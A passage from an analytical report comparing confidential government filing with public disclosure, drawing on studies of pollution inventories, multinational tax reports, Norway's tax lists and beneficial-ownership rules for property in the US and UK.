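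Bui concludes that disclosure probably worked mainly because state and local officials used the data to write stricter rules, and that the effect of disclosure has been overstated. Some states did nothing beyond the federal programme, others added grants, technical help or wider reporting, and a third group set statewide targets for cutting toxic releases by 10% to 70%. Refineries in the states with targets released significantly less for their size.

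Bui classified the states by their laws as of 1999, after most of the reductions had happened, so some of the targets may have come after the clean-up, which weakens the comparison. But other evidence also suggests that officials contributed to the reductions. A 1998 study by Patten found that disclosure led states with severe pollution to put more resources into environmental programmes, as Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) note in *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution*. In a survey of plants in the early 1990s, the most common reasons given for cutting releases were compliance with regulations and employees' health.

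If emissions fell mainly because officials read the inventory, a confidential registry open to state regulators might have achieved much of the same reduction. This would be the government-only route (pF), with the inventory showing legislators where to impose penalties. But state politicians may have set their targets because voters could see the figures. In another survey, more than half of corporate leaders said that pressure from community activists had affected their companies' behaviour. Bui's data cannot distinguish regulators who acted on the inventory itself from those who responded to public pressure.

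### Who could make use of the figures

Although the inventory was public, it was not easy to use, because for years it listed only the pounds of each chemical released, with no measure of how dangerous each one was. A plant that released 10,000 fewer pounds of a mild solvent but 100 more pounds of a chemical a thousand times as toxic would look much cleaner, even though its releases had become more dangerous.

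In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp compared two ways that state governments used the inventory's data. Some states circulated the raw figures for their own plants. Those plants released fewer pounds, but the risk to health hardly changed. Other states analysed the data and published reports that people could follow, and health risks fell significantly. Firms seem to have improved whichever figure readers were looking at. Bae and colleagues judge that circulating raw data was ineffective, and in some cases counterproductive.

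Organised readers, such as environmental groups, may also help. Kraft, Abel and Stephan studied 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997. States with more environmental group members per head tended to have more plants that reduced their releases for every plant that increased them. This is only a correlation, and these states differ from others in many ways. Membership was also a poor predictor of whether plants generated less total waste, which includes waste they recycle, treat or burn for energy. Plants in states with strong campaigners may have handled their waste better without producing less of it.

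House buyers could also use the inventory, but Bui and Mayer found no significant effect of reported releases on prices in repeat sales of Massachusetts homes. The inventory does seem to have influenced where companies built. After it identified some counties as among the dirtiest in the country, fewer plants in polluting industries opened there, and openings in clean industries rose by more than those in polluting industries fell, according to Census Bureau records. The shift was largest in rich counties and went the other way in poor ones. National totals would not reveal this kind of change, in which publication helps some communities and leaves others with more pollution.

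Existing plants also varied in their response. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel tracked plants that had to disclose more after EPA lengthened the list of chemicals. Plants close to their company's headquarters or to its other plants improved more than isolated ones. Large plants did worse than small ones where there were few other employers nearby, perhaps because residents are reluctant to confront a factory their town depends on. These comparisons show which plants responded best, but they cannot measure the total effect of disclosure because every plant studied had to disclose.

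Cordis and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of outsiders. They studied state freedom-of-information laws, which let people request unpublished government documents. The inventory was already public in every state, so a stronger law mainly gave people access to the regulator's own files, such as inspection records and enforcement decisions.

The researchers scored each state's law from 1 to 9, based on features such as time limits, fees and penalties for officials who refuse to comply. They then followed the toxic releases of listed companies from 1991 to 2020 and compared states whose score changed with states whose score did not. Each extra point was associated with about 5% lower emissions. Plants just inside a state with a stronger law also polluted less than comparable plants just over the border, which makes a regional economic slump an unlikely explanation.

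The effect appeared mainly in states with lenient environmental policies and more public corruption. Outsiders were probably threatening firms directly and also making officials do their jobs, which raised the chance of detection and action (p). This is stronger evidence for public access than the national decline in releases, but it relies on the same self-reported figures, and a plant that expects more scrutiny might lower its estimates without cutting its emissions.

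### Greenhouse gas reporting as a second test

In 2010 EPA launched a similar programme for greenhouse gases, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Large sites must report their emissions each year, and EPA publishes the figures online. For power plants, the programme avoids one of the biggest problems with the toxics data, because the Department of Energy had already been collecting figures for years, including for plants too small to report to EPA. Those earlier figures were much harder for the public to find, so the new programme did more to make these plants' emissions visible than to inform the government.

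*Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller, 2024) describes a difference-in-differences study of the programme. Muller and two colleagues compared plants that emitted more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year, and so had to report, with plants below that threshold. After 2010, the emission rate (tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity) at reporting plants fell by 7% relative to the others. The fall was 10% at plants with publicly traded owners and 14% at plants whose owners were in the S&P 500 share index.

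Muller attributes the larger falls to pressure from shareholders. But Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that, in the toxics inventory, privately owned plants improved more than those of listed companies. Investors may care more about carbon, which governments might tax or cap across a whole industry, than about a chemical that worries people in one town. Tomar (2023) estimated that the programme cut greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9%, and linked the cut to firms comparing themselves with their peers and worrying about future regulation.

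But some companies owned power plants on both sides of the disclosure threshold, and emission rates at their plants below it rose by between 25% and 60%. Muller concludes that these companies moved production to places where they did not have to disclose. A power company can do this without shrinking, whereas a multinational can escape a tax-reporting threshold only by keeping the whole group small.

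This shift may have been smaller in tons than the percentages suggest. A company might have one plant that emits a million tons a year and another that emits 20,000. If both generate as much electricity as before, a 7% fall in the first plant's emission rate cuts 70,000 tons, and a 60% rise in the second's adds 12,000. The company's total emissions still fall, though those of a company with many small plants might not.

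The shift also complicates the main result, because the 7% is a gap between two groups and part of it could reflect dirtier plants below the threshold rather than cleaner ones above it. If reporting plants had cut their rates by 4% while the comparison plants raised theirs by 3%, the gap would be about the same. Muller advises governments to make reporting rules as broad as possible. Applying the threshold to a company's total emissions across all its plants would remove much of the reason to move output.

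Competitors also read these figures. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Carbon reporting rules linked to 3% to 4% rise in new establishments* that industries required to report greenhouse gases gained 3% to 4% more new business establishments than other industries once the data became public. That may be good for competition, but new sites also produce emissions. The research does not establish whether total emissions fell when emissions from the new sites are included.

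### Where the two programmes stand

EPA still runs the Toxics Release Inventory and continues to expand it. The agency has published preliminary 2024 data from more than 21,000 facilities and added another of the PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Plants had to start tracking this chemical in January 2026, with first reports due by July 2027 and a reporting threshold of only 100 pounds, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution*.

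The greenhouse gas programme may largely disappear. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 source categories and to suspend it for oil and gas systems until 2034. About 8,200 large emitters had to report when Chemnick (2026) published *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. After making the proposal, EPA moved the deadline for their 2025 figures from March to 30 October 2026 and said it expected to settle the proposal by then. It had still not finalised the proposal on 13 October, according to Jones (2026), *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*.

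A public registry can depend on the government of the day as much as a confidential one does. But publication creates readers who notice when the data are at risk, including some of the firms that file. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how the oil and gas industry has tried to weaken the rules on reporting methane while keeping the federal system, which it relies on. Companies may have to keep collecting the figures even if the federal requirement ends, because several states are expanding their own greenhouse gas reporting (Beveridge & Diamond, *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*).

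## Multinationals' tax reports, first confidential and then public

The effects of filing and publication are easier to separate in multinationals' tax reports than in the pollution inventory, where both began together. Since 2016, large multinationals have filed confidential country-by-country reports showing where they earn profits and pay tax. The European Union now requires them to publish part of this information, most for the first time by the end of 2026. Tax authorities already have the reports, so publication mainly adds outside readers.

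### What the reports contain

A multinational can lower its tax bill by moving profits on paper to a low-tax country. A subsidiary there may own the group's brand and charge the other subsidiaries for using it, which reduces taxable profits where the customers live. De Simone and Olbert (2021) explain in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* that tax authorities used to see little of what a company did abroad. An authority could not easily tell that a group with 5,000 local staff was booking most of its profits in a foreign office of 20 people.

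The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, designed the report to close this gap. *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) describes how the report works. A group with revenue of at least €750 million lists its subsidiaries and states its revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets, such as buildings, in each country. The parent company files the report with its home tax authority, which shares it with the authorities of other countries where the group operates. The authorities must keep the report confidential, and they use it to decide which companies to audit. The OECD estimated that the threshold would exempt 85% to 90% of multinational groups, but that the reports would still cover about 90% of corporate tax revenue.

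The public versions contain less than the confidential ones. *Comply, Refuse, or Defer* (Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta, 2026) compares the EU's public report with the confidential one. Australia has its own public version, which two of its ministers outline in *World-leading tax transparency puts multinational profits in the spotlight* (Leigh and Mulino, 2026).

| | Confidential report | EU public report | Australian public report |
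|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | €750 million in revenue | €750 million in revenue, two years running | A$1 billion in global income |
| Countries shown separately | All | EU members and countries on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions | Australia and 40 others |
| Tangible assets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sales within the group shown separately | Yes | No | Yes |

Publication may also affect officials a little. Some authorities never receive a group's confidential report, because countries don't exchange reports that a local subsidiary has filed in the parent's place. A newspaper story may also lead an authority to read a report it had ignored. The tax reports are therefore an imperfect test of what outside readers add.

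### What confidential filing changed

Researchers measure the reports' effect mainly by a company's effective tax rate, its tax divided by its pre-tax profit. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, compared companies above and below the €750 million threshold and found that the reports raised effective tax rates by 1 to 2 percentage points. Hugger estimated a rise of about one point in a sample of about 11,000 companies from 98 countries. The rise was larger for companies whose profit shifting had become easier to detect, which suggests that they were worried about auditors. De Simone and Olbert found that the companies with the most reputation to lose did not drive the changes they measured. Since no outsider could read the filings, these findings are good evidence that reporting to governments alone can change how companies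 behave.

However, Hugger found no rise in the total tax companies paid. A company that pays 24 in tax on a profit of 100 has an effective rate of 24%. If its profit falls to 96 and it still pays 24, its rate rises to 25% but governments collect nothing extra. Hugger suggests that companies reduced their economic activity and used past losses to reduce their tax bills, but the data aren't enough to show whether they did.

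The reports also let an auditor compare where a group books its profits with where it has staff and equipment. A group can reduce any mismatch between the two without paying more tax. In the hypothetical example below, country A taxes profits at 25% and country B at 5%.

| Response | Profit in A | Profit in B | Assets in A | Assets in B | A's share of assets minus its share of profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
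| None | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 60 points | 9 |
| Book 30 more of the profit in A | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 30 points | 15 |
| Sell half of the assets in A | 20 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 47 points | 9 |
| Move half of the assets in A to B | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 points | 9 |

Moving assets to the low-tax country reduces the mismatch most but raises no tax. Companies seem to have used each of these responses. Joshi found some decline in profit shifting from 2018, but judged the effect limited. Joshi, Markle and Robinson (2026), in *Private Country-by-Country Reporting and the Misalignment between Profits and Economic Activity*, found that the mismatch narrowed. But subsidiaries with a lot of activity and little profit, the ones most likely to have been shifting profits out, narrowed it by cutting their fixed assets.

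De Simone and Olbert found that companies moved activity towards low-tax countries. They studied subsidiaries in six European countries with favourable tax regimes, including Ireland and Luxembourg. After 2016, tangible assets as a share of total assets rose about two percentage points more in subsidiaries whose groups had to report than in those whose groups did not. Spending on staff rose about 5% more. The groups' total investment did not clearly change, so the new assets probably came at the expense of other countries. Companies also closed subsidiaries in tax havens around the world. A government that hoped to recover taxable profits could have lost jobs and factories instead.

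Some companies avoided having to file the reports by staying below the €750 million revenue threshold. Hugger found that by 2018 the concentration of companies just below it had risen by more than 20%. Unlike the American power companies that moved output between plants, a multinational has to hold down its total revenue. It can delay an investment, book a sale in a different year or split itself up. *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, a later article by Hugger, gives the example of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company. HTC's revenue was more than twice the threshold before it sold much of its business to Google in 2017 and 93% of the threshold afterwards, though it may well have had other reasons to sell. Private companies and those with more aggressive tax planning were the most likely to cluster just below the threshold.

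Bernard and colleagues found European firms staying small to avoid publishing their accounts. The multinationals stayed below the threshold for a report that only tax authorities could read, so publication is not the only reason firms avoid crossing reporting thresholds. The multinationals may also have feared that the reports would leak or that governments would later make them public. The second fear was reasonable, since the EU later required large multinationals to publish similar reports.

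### Banks published first

The EU had already tried public reporting in banking. Since 2014, banks based in the EU have had to publish their turnover, profit and tax for each country. Overesch and Wolff found that this raised the banks' effective tax rates by about 2.5 percentage points, mainly at banks with subsidiaries in tax havens. In *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, Soffe and Incerti (2026) report that researchers at the EU Tax Observatory estimated a rise of 3.6 points.

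Joshi, Outslay and Persson, however, found little evidence that banks' overall tax avoidance fell. Banks shifted less profit through their financial subsidiaries but more through their non-financial ones, which did not have to report. Dutt and colleagues found no unusual movement in bank share prices, perhaps because investors valued the extra information about as much as they disliked the loss of tax savings.

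Even the higher estimates do not show that publication works better than confidential filing. As Hugger points out, banks had to publish before the confidential reports existed, so auditors and the public received the new information at the same time. A bank might have paid more tax because it feared the auditors or because it feared the public.

### How companies prepared for publication

In 2021 the EU agreed to extend public tax reporting to large multinationals in every industry except banking. Banks kept their older, less detailed reports. Soffe and Incerti studied how companies responded before most of them had to publish. They compared 735 European listed companies that were above the €750 million threshold, or likely to grow past it, with smaller ones. They measured the cash tax each company paid worldwide as a share of its pre-tax profit from 2019 to 2023.

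Across all industries, large companies' tax rates rose by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points more than smaller companies' rates, depending on the sample. Most of these estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the researchers report no average effect. But the estimates are about as large as the effect of confidential filing, and the data are too noisy to rule out that publication raised rates by as much as confidential filing had.

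The results varied widely by industry. Effective tax rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in energy and utilities and in real estate, but showed no clear change among makers of industrial goods and materials. Energy and property companies had attracted a lot of bad press as fuel and housing costs rose. In both industries, the increase was concentrated among companies with an ESG score, which rates their environmental, social and governance record. Rating agencies usually score companies that investors already watch closely. In one sample of real estate firms, rates rose by 12 points at companies with a score and by 3 points at those without. The samples are small, though, and the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the gap.

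The global minimum tax is the main rival explanation. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals, defined by the same €750 million threshold, should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. Companies that expected tax havens to become less useful might have started to leave them early. Soffe and Incerti therefore ended their data in 2023, before the tax took effect in the EU. They also compared European companies with American ones that had no EU subsidiaries, so the comparison group included large companies that expected the minimum tax but did not have to publish in Europe. With this comparison, the estimate for energy companies fell from more than 9 points to about 5, while the one for real estate remained large.

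Soffe and Incerti also argue that the minimum tax should not affect companies more if they care about their reputation. This argument is less persuasive, because companies with ESG scores may also have more foreign profits subject to the minimum tax. Real estate companies also started with an average tax rate of about 12%, below the new minimum. European governments imposed windfall taxes on energy companies from 2022, which further complicates the analysis. The result held when the researchers left out companies that had paid these taxes, but they accept that they cannot fully separate the two effects.

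The banks provide a cleaner comparison because the minimum tax applied to them but the new publication rule did not. Large banks' effective tax rates fell by more than 7 points relative to those of smaller banks, mostly because they paid less tax, not because their profits rose. The drop was largest when the researchers divided the banks at €750 million, which suggests a link to the minimum tax. But interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which may have affected large and small banks differently.

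The banks still published the same figures, but fewer people paid attention to them. Soffe and Incerti counted the reports on international tax by six research and campaign groups. Before the 2021 announcement, almost all the reports about a single industry were about banks. Afterwards the groups turned to energy and real estate. A website where Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, had tracked the taxes of Europe's largest banks now links to a gaming platform. Tax rates fell less at the very largest banks and at those that serve consumers, which remained more exposed to criticism.

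This suggests that publication works by drawing the attention of journalists and campaigners, and that its effect can fade while the register stays open. An earlier British case also supports this, in which some companies ignored a legal duty to list their subsidiaries until a public campaign pressed them to comply. Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde found that those companies' effective tax rates then rose by about 2.7 percentage points.

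Still, Soffe and Incerti measured how companies reacted to the prospect of publicity, since most had published nothing yet. A company might pay more tax for a few years so that its first public figures look respectable, and then go back to paying less. Another might ignore the new rule until a newspaper names it. The study also covers only listed companies, although private ones must publish too and probably attract less publicity.

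### The first public reports

Romania applied the EU rules early, and the first public reports there were due by the end of 2024, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Aliprandi and colleagues estimated that 569 multinationals based outside the EU should have published one, but found reports from only about 20% of them. Romania had set no specific penalty for failing to publish. The rule still produced a lot of new information, since 128 of the 160 multinationals that published Romanian figures for 2023 had not done so the year before.

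The reports were often incomplete. In 35 of 164, the Romanian subsidiary explained that its parent company had not supplied figures for the rest of the group, and EU law cannot force a parent outside the EU to supply them. Apple, Nestlé and Procter & Gamble all disclosed only their Romanian business. In another 21 reports, companies used a clause that lets them withhold commercially sensitive figures for up to five years. Reports that covered several countries could still combine most of the world into a single line, which accounted for 71% of profits. The Fair Tax Foundation, which campaigns for companies to be open about tax, judged 56% of 190 reports to be good attempts at openness, but only 40% of those from American groups.

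The reports are also hard to find. The EU has no central website for them, so Aliprandi and colleagues searched company websites in several languages and copied the figures out of PDF files by hand. A journalist with a day to write a story is unlikely to do the same, so publication will have less effect if it depends on public attention.

Reports from famous companies do attract readers. Microsoft published a fuller report in June 2026. Within a day or so, The Irish Times' *Microsoft's Irish business paid $5.6bn in corporation tax last year* (2026) had calculated that the company's $47 billion profit in Ireland equalled $7 million per Irish employee. The $5.6 billion in tax was almost nine-tenths of the corporate tax Microsoft paid across the EU, which Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Microsoft zahlt 6,3 Milliarden Dollar Steuern in der EU* put at $6.3 billion.

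Australia made its reports easier to use by having companies submit them to the tax office, which then publishes them, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *New transparency milestone makes large business tax data public* (2026). The office released the first 382 on 12 November 2026 and expects to publish more in May 2027. Five days after the release, FACT Coalition's *Australia Releases First Country-by-Country Tax Reports* (2026) highlighted that Apple paid 9.4% tax on nearly $37 billion of profits in Singapore. Apple's Romanian report had contained nothing about Singapore. Quantrill's *Who is dodging what and where?*, written for another campaign group, identified Singapore and Switzerland as the tax havens that companies in the first batch seemed to use most. The ministers who announced the release noted that such patterns do not prove that a company has broken the law.

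Most EU reports are due by the end of December 2026, so it is too early to measure whether companies pay more tax once their figures are public.

### Norway's searchable tax lists

Norway has a longer history of making individual taxpayers' records public. Norwegians usually had to visit a local office during a few weeks of the year to look up one another's income and tax, until the records became searchable online in 2001. This made the records easier for everyone else to read but gave the tax authority no new information.

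The internet added little to public access in municipalities where people could already buy a printed catalogue of local residents' income and tax. *Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015) used a difference-in-differences design to compare business owners in those places with business owners elsewhere. Where the internet greatly improved access, business owners' reported income rose by about 3% relative to the comparison group. The study focused on business owners because employers report their staff's wages directly to the tax authority, so employees have less opportunity to underreport their income.

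Some business owners may have been ashamed to look like tax cheats. Others may have feared that a neighbour would notice their expensive car, look up their modest declared income and report them to the tax office. In that case, publication raised the chance of detection (p) as well as the social cost of being found out (qR).

Norway later made searching less private. Since 2011 people have had to log in to search the records, and since 2014 taxpayers have been able to see who looked them up. Searches fell sharply after the second change, although the records remained public. Being identified gives curious neighbours a reason not to search, but it matters much less to a journalist who plans to publish a story under their own name.

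## Owners behind property purchases: confidential reports in the US, a public register in the UK

When a company buys property, land records may name only the company, not the people who own it. The US Treasury began collecting these owners' names in confidence in 2016, and the United Kingdom began publishing them in 2022. Three researchers studied both rules and found a clear effect only in the UK. They think publicity is part of the reason, but the rules also differed in several other ways.

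### How a shell company hides a buyer

A shell company holds assets or moves money but does no other business. Suppose an official who has taken bribes wants a $5 million flat in Miami. The official pays an agent to set up a Delaware company whose director is a nominee, someone who lends their name. The company buys the flat, so the land records show only the company. Until recently, American states did not ask who really owned a new company, and some required less information to form one than a library requires to issue a card. To make the official harder to trace, a company in the British Virgin Islands can own the Delaware company, and a trust in Jersey can own that one. An investigator then needs help from three jurisdictions to find the buyer.

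American mortgage lenders must find out who owns a company that borrows from them and report suspicious activity to the government. Estate agents and lawyers had no such duty, so buyers could avoid scrutiny by purchasing through a company and not borrowing. The property trade calls a purchase without a loan "all-cash", even when the buyer pays by cheque or bank transfer.

Many people use companies to buy homes for lawful reasons, including privacy. A New York Times investigation found that shell companies bought almost half of American homes priced at $5 million or more. But shell companies are especially common in corruption cases. Companies from highly secretive offshore jurisdictions owned over 75% of the London properties that Transparency International UK linked to corruption investigations, compared with 1.3% of all London properties.

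### The American orders

In January 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, issued its first "geographic targeting orders" for property. They covered companies' all-cash purchases of homes for more than $3 million in Manhattan or $1 million in Miami-Dade County. Title insurers, who protect buyers against other people's claims to a property, had to report to FinCEN anyone who controlled more than 25% of the purchasing company. FinCEN did not publish this information.

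Each order lasted 180 days, but FinCEN kept renewing them. By the end of 2018 the orders covered 22 counties, all with a price threshold of $300,000. These counties accounted for more than 40% of the country's all-cash purchases by companies. The orders never covered trusts, and they left out wire transfers for more than a year.

Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, tested whether the orders deterred buyers. They used records of home sales from 2014 to 2019 from the property website Zillow. Their main analysis covered 18 of the 22 counties, of which two came under an order in January 2016, 11 in July 2016 and five in November 2018.

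Because the orders began at different times, the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences method, comparing each group of counties with others that did not yet have an order. Clark County, Nevada, which contains Las Vegas, did not come under an order until November 2018, so it could serve as a comparison for Los Angeles in 2017. Counties that never had an order could serve as comparisons throughout. The staggered timing helps because an unrelated shock to the property market is unlikely to reach each group just as its order begins.

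In the year after an order, companies' all-cash purchases fell by about 4% relative to the comparison counties. The margin of error ran from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%, so the result is consistent with no effect. Purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders should not have affected, changed similarly. In Miami, companies' purchases dropped soon after the first order, but other purchases of expensive homes fell there too.

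These totals might miss a small number of deterred criminals, so the researchers also looked at the most suspicious purchases. They found no overall fall in purchases by newly formed companies, companies set up by mass-formation agents, or companies from the most secretive states. Buyers also did not appear to switch to trusts or to banks with poor compliance records.

The price thresholds offered another way to detect avoidance. A company buying a flat in Miami in 2017 triggered a report at $1,000,001 but not at $999,999. If buyers had feared the report, some would have negotiated a slightly lower price, and sales would have bunched just below the threshold. The researchers found no bunching at any of the five thresholds they examined. They did find it in New York at $1 million, where a 1% tax on the whole price begins. Buyers there adjusted prices to save about $10,000 in tax, so if many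 of them had been seriously worried about FinCEN, they would probably have adjusted prices to avoid the report too. Multinationals, by contrast, bunched below the threshold for confidential tax reports, which tax authorities used to choose audits.

### The dispute over a 70% fall

By contrast, an earlier study by Hundtofte and Rantala, which used the same Zillow data over a shorter period, found that companies' all-cash purchases fell by about 70% after the orders began. If that is right, a confidential filing would have driven most company buyers out of the market.

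Collin and colleagues attribute the fall to how Hundtofte and Rantala identified companies. Zillow's records include a two-letter code for the type of buyer, such as "CO" for a company. Hundtofte and Rantala used this code and left out sales where it was blank. Between 2015 and 2019, it was blank for 46% of company buyers but less than 1% of individuals, and blanks became much more common from 2016, when the orders began.

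This could create a false decline. Suppose companies make 100 purchases a month both before and after an order, but the code is missing from 10 of them before the order and 60 after. A researcher who drops the blanks will count 90 purchases a month and then 40, an apparent fall of 56% even though the number of purchases hasn't changed.

Collin and colleagues instead searched buyers' names for words such as "LLC" and "Corporation". They found about 4.5 million company purchases between 2015 and 2019, compared with 2.6 million using the code, and the sudden fall disappeared. Whoever compiled the data seems to have added the code, and it was missing even more often for sellers, who had nothing to report, so it is unlikely that buyers left it blank to avoid the orders.

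The researchers also reproduced Hundtofte and Rantala's graph and extended it to the end of 2019. Even with the old method, company purchases returned to their earlier level while the orders were still in force. Misclassification therefore explains the 70% fall much better than deterrence does.

### What the Treasury did with the reports

The orders could deter buyers only if someone used the reports to find them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that FinCEN took more than three years to begin checking whether any title insurer was complying, and more than two years to systematically contact all the law enforcement agencies that might want the reports. FinCEN has since revised its procedures.

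Some required reports never reached FinCEN. It had received 23,659 by August 2019, but Collin and colleagues counted at least 26,415 purchases that should have been reported, even without the Texas counties, where prices were unavailable. FinCEN also had no clear way to tell whether a report named the real owner. Several agencies used the reports in investigations, but in 2020 officials knew of no property that the government had seized because of them. In terms of the deterrence inequality, the orders probably did little to raise the chance of detection and action (p), or at least gave buyers little reason to think it had risen.

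There may also have been too few criminals among the buyers for their departure to show. Collin and colleagues doubt this, because 37% of the purchase reports named someone who had already appeared in a bank's suspicious activity report. But banks often file suspicious activity reports to protect themselves from regulators, and the FBI linked only about 7% of the purchase reports to its own cases. If criminals made up 7% of company buyers before the orders and all of them left, purchases would have fallen by 7%, which is well within the study's margin of error. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a mass departure of company buyers than against the loss of a small criminal minority.

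### The British register

In 2016 the British government promised a public register of the owners behind foreign companies that hold British property, but the plan stalled for years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 made London's reputation as a home for oligarchs' money an urgent political problem. The government introduced a bill on 1 March, and it became law about two weeks later.

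The Register of Overseas Entities opened on 1 August 2022. Foreign companies must name anyone who holds 25% or more of their shares or votes, or who otherwise controls them. Companies House, which also keeps the register of British companies, publishes the names. A company that buys property must file before it can obtain legal title. Companies that had bought property since 1999 had until 31 January 2023 to file, even if they sold it in the meantime. Penalties include daily fines and up to five years in prison.

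In *The End of Londongrad?*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) studied the register's effect in England and Wales. They pre-registered the study by publishing their planned analysis before examining the data from February 2022 onwards. This makes it harder to try many comparisons and report only the one with a striking result.

Every foreign company had to file, so the researchers had no exempt group of foreign buyers for comparison. They compared companies from 53 tax havens with companies from 81 other places. They reasoned that people often choose a haven for its secrecy, so owners of haven companies had more to lose from the register. The study therefore measures only how much more haven companies reacted than other foreign companies, not any reaction the two groups shared.

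Purchases by the two groups had followed similar trends for two years, but from early 2022 those by haven companies fell relative to the other group's. Companies from the average haven bought 3.6 fewer properties a month, worth about £4.8 million, or about a quarter of their average monthly spending between 2020 and 2023. The effect was strongest for homes.

Most of the purchases came from five havens, including Jersey, Guernsey and the British Virgin Islands. Without them, the estimated fall is only about £480,000 a month per haven, though it remains statistically significant. The total reduction to the end of 2023 is about £5.6 billion with the five included and £550 million without them.

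The researchers departed from their plan in one important way. They had intended to repeat the comparison after reweighting the other countries to resemble the havens in how much property they held, but no set of weights could match the five largest havens. With those five removed, the method relied heavily on the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, and it no longer showed a significant fall. The researchers consider that version unreliable, and a comparison that depends on three countries is weak. Still, the difficulty of matching the havens shows how few places resemble Jersey or Guernsey closely enough to indicate what would have happened there without the register.

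Existing owners reacted less than new buyers. Havens' total holdings were about 5% lower in the end relative to the control group, a result that is barely significant by a lenient statistical standard. Sales by haven companies did not clearly change. The monthly sales figures leave out sales to individuals, so a brief sell-off might not show up in them, but a lasting one would have reduced total holdings further. House prices didn't fall in the areas where haven companies owned the most property, probably because they owned only a small share of homes even there.

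### What the register leaves out

The public often can't see who benefits from a property even when its owner has filed. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) matched the UK register to land records from 1 August 2023 and found 152,000 properties held by foreign companies. For 71% of them, essential information about the owners was missing or not public.

Most of the gaps were lawful. About 69,000 properties involved a trust, and the government kept the names of trust beneficiaries off the public register. A similar number belonged to companies that listed another company as an owner, though that second company's owners should have appeared in some other register. For 11,000 properties, the company reported no owner, most likely because nobody held 25% or more of it. Companies that appeared to have broken the law by not registering held between 6% and 9% of all the properties.

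The government objected that the register's purpose was to reveal who owned the foreign company, not who benefited from the property. It also argued that only officials needed to see information about trusts. Advani and colleagues found that even officials lacked essential information about 38% of the companies.

A newer count suggests that the problem persisted. Collin and colleagues followed chains of ownership through the register for companies that had filed by the start of 2024. They traced 73% of haven companies to a named person or a British company. After they removed people who were probably nominees, the share fell to 42%, compared with 65% for companies from elsewhere. This count covers companies, so it isn't directly comparable with the 71% of properties. The 42% may be too low, because the researchers treated anyone with an address in a tax haven as a nominee, and some real owners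 live in places such as Jersey.

### Whether publicity explains the difference

Collin and colleagues argue that the British rule worked better partly because anyone could read the filings. Journalists have used the register in dozens of stories about the property of sanctioned oligarchs and politically connected families. Campaigners have also checked the data and complained about its gaps, and their complaints may lead owners to expect stricter enforcement later. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test this explanation directly, and the two rules differed in much more than who could read the filings.

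| | US orders | UK register |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the owner's name | FinCEN and agencies it shares reports with | Anyone, with exceptions such as trusts |
| Who must file | The title insurer | The foreign company |
| Area | Up to 22 counties | The whole country |
| Property already owned | Not covered | Covered if bought since 1999 |
| Duration | 180 days, renewable | Permanent |
| Result of not filing | Uncertain liability for the insurer | No legal title for a new buyer, fines and possible prison |

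Britain's block on legal title may matter most. Under the American orders, an official had to notice a missing report and then pursue the insurer. In Britain, a foreign company that bought property without filing could not become its legal owner, so the penalty took effect without an investigation. A confidential register could have the same rule. But the block only makes buyers file something, and a buyer who could safely name a nominee would have little reason not to buy.

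The wider reach of the British rule is a less helpful explanation. An American buyer who feared the orders could have bought a house in a county they did not cover, an option the British rule did not leave. That option should have made purchases in the covered counties fall more, but they hardly fell at all. The exemption for wire transfers gave buyers no reason to leave those counties, because they could pay by wire to avoid a report and still buy the same house.

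The war could also explain part of the British decline, because Russian buyers faced sanctions and a falling rouble, and banks and lawyers became wary of them. To test this, Collin and colleagues removed havens from the analysis one at a time, starting with those most popular with Russians. On most measures, they could remove between 10 and 13 havens before the fall in purchases lost statistical significance, and the estimates stayed negative throughout. Purchases also kept falling after the register opened in August. Sanctions on Russians are therefore unlikely to account for the whole decline.

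But the war may also have changed what other buyers expected of the British government. Ministers had promised to expose corrupt money and were freezing oligarchs' assets. A corrupt official from another country might well have feared that Britain would act on even a confidential filing. In that case the expected penalty (pF) and the threat from outside readers (qR) rose at the same time, and the study can't separate their effects.

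If the same number of criminals had left each market, the fall in purchases would also have been easier to see in the British study, because it covered companies from places known for secrecy, where more of the owners would have had something to hide. The American study covered all companies that paid cash, many of them presumably ordinary landlords and investors.

Some British evidence does suggest that publicity itself deters owners. Holdings tended to shrink more in havens where the register revealed more of the owners. If fear of the government were the only deterrent, owners whose names went to officials but not to the public should have been just as likely to leave. But this correlation depends heavily on a few large havens, and many of the owners hidden from the public were hidden from officials too. People who hold property through family trusts may also have had less reason to sell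 in the first place.

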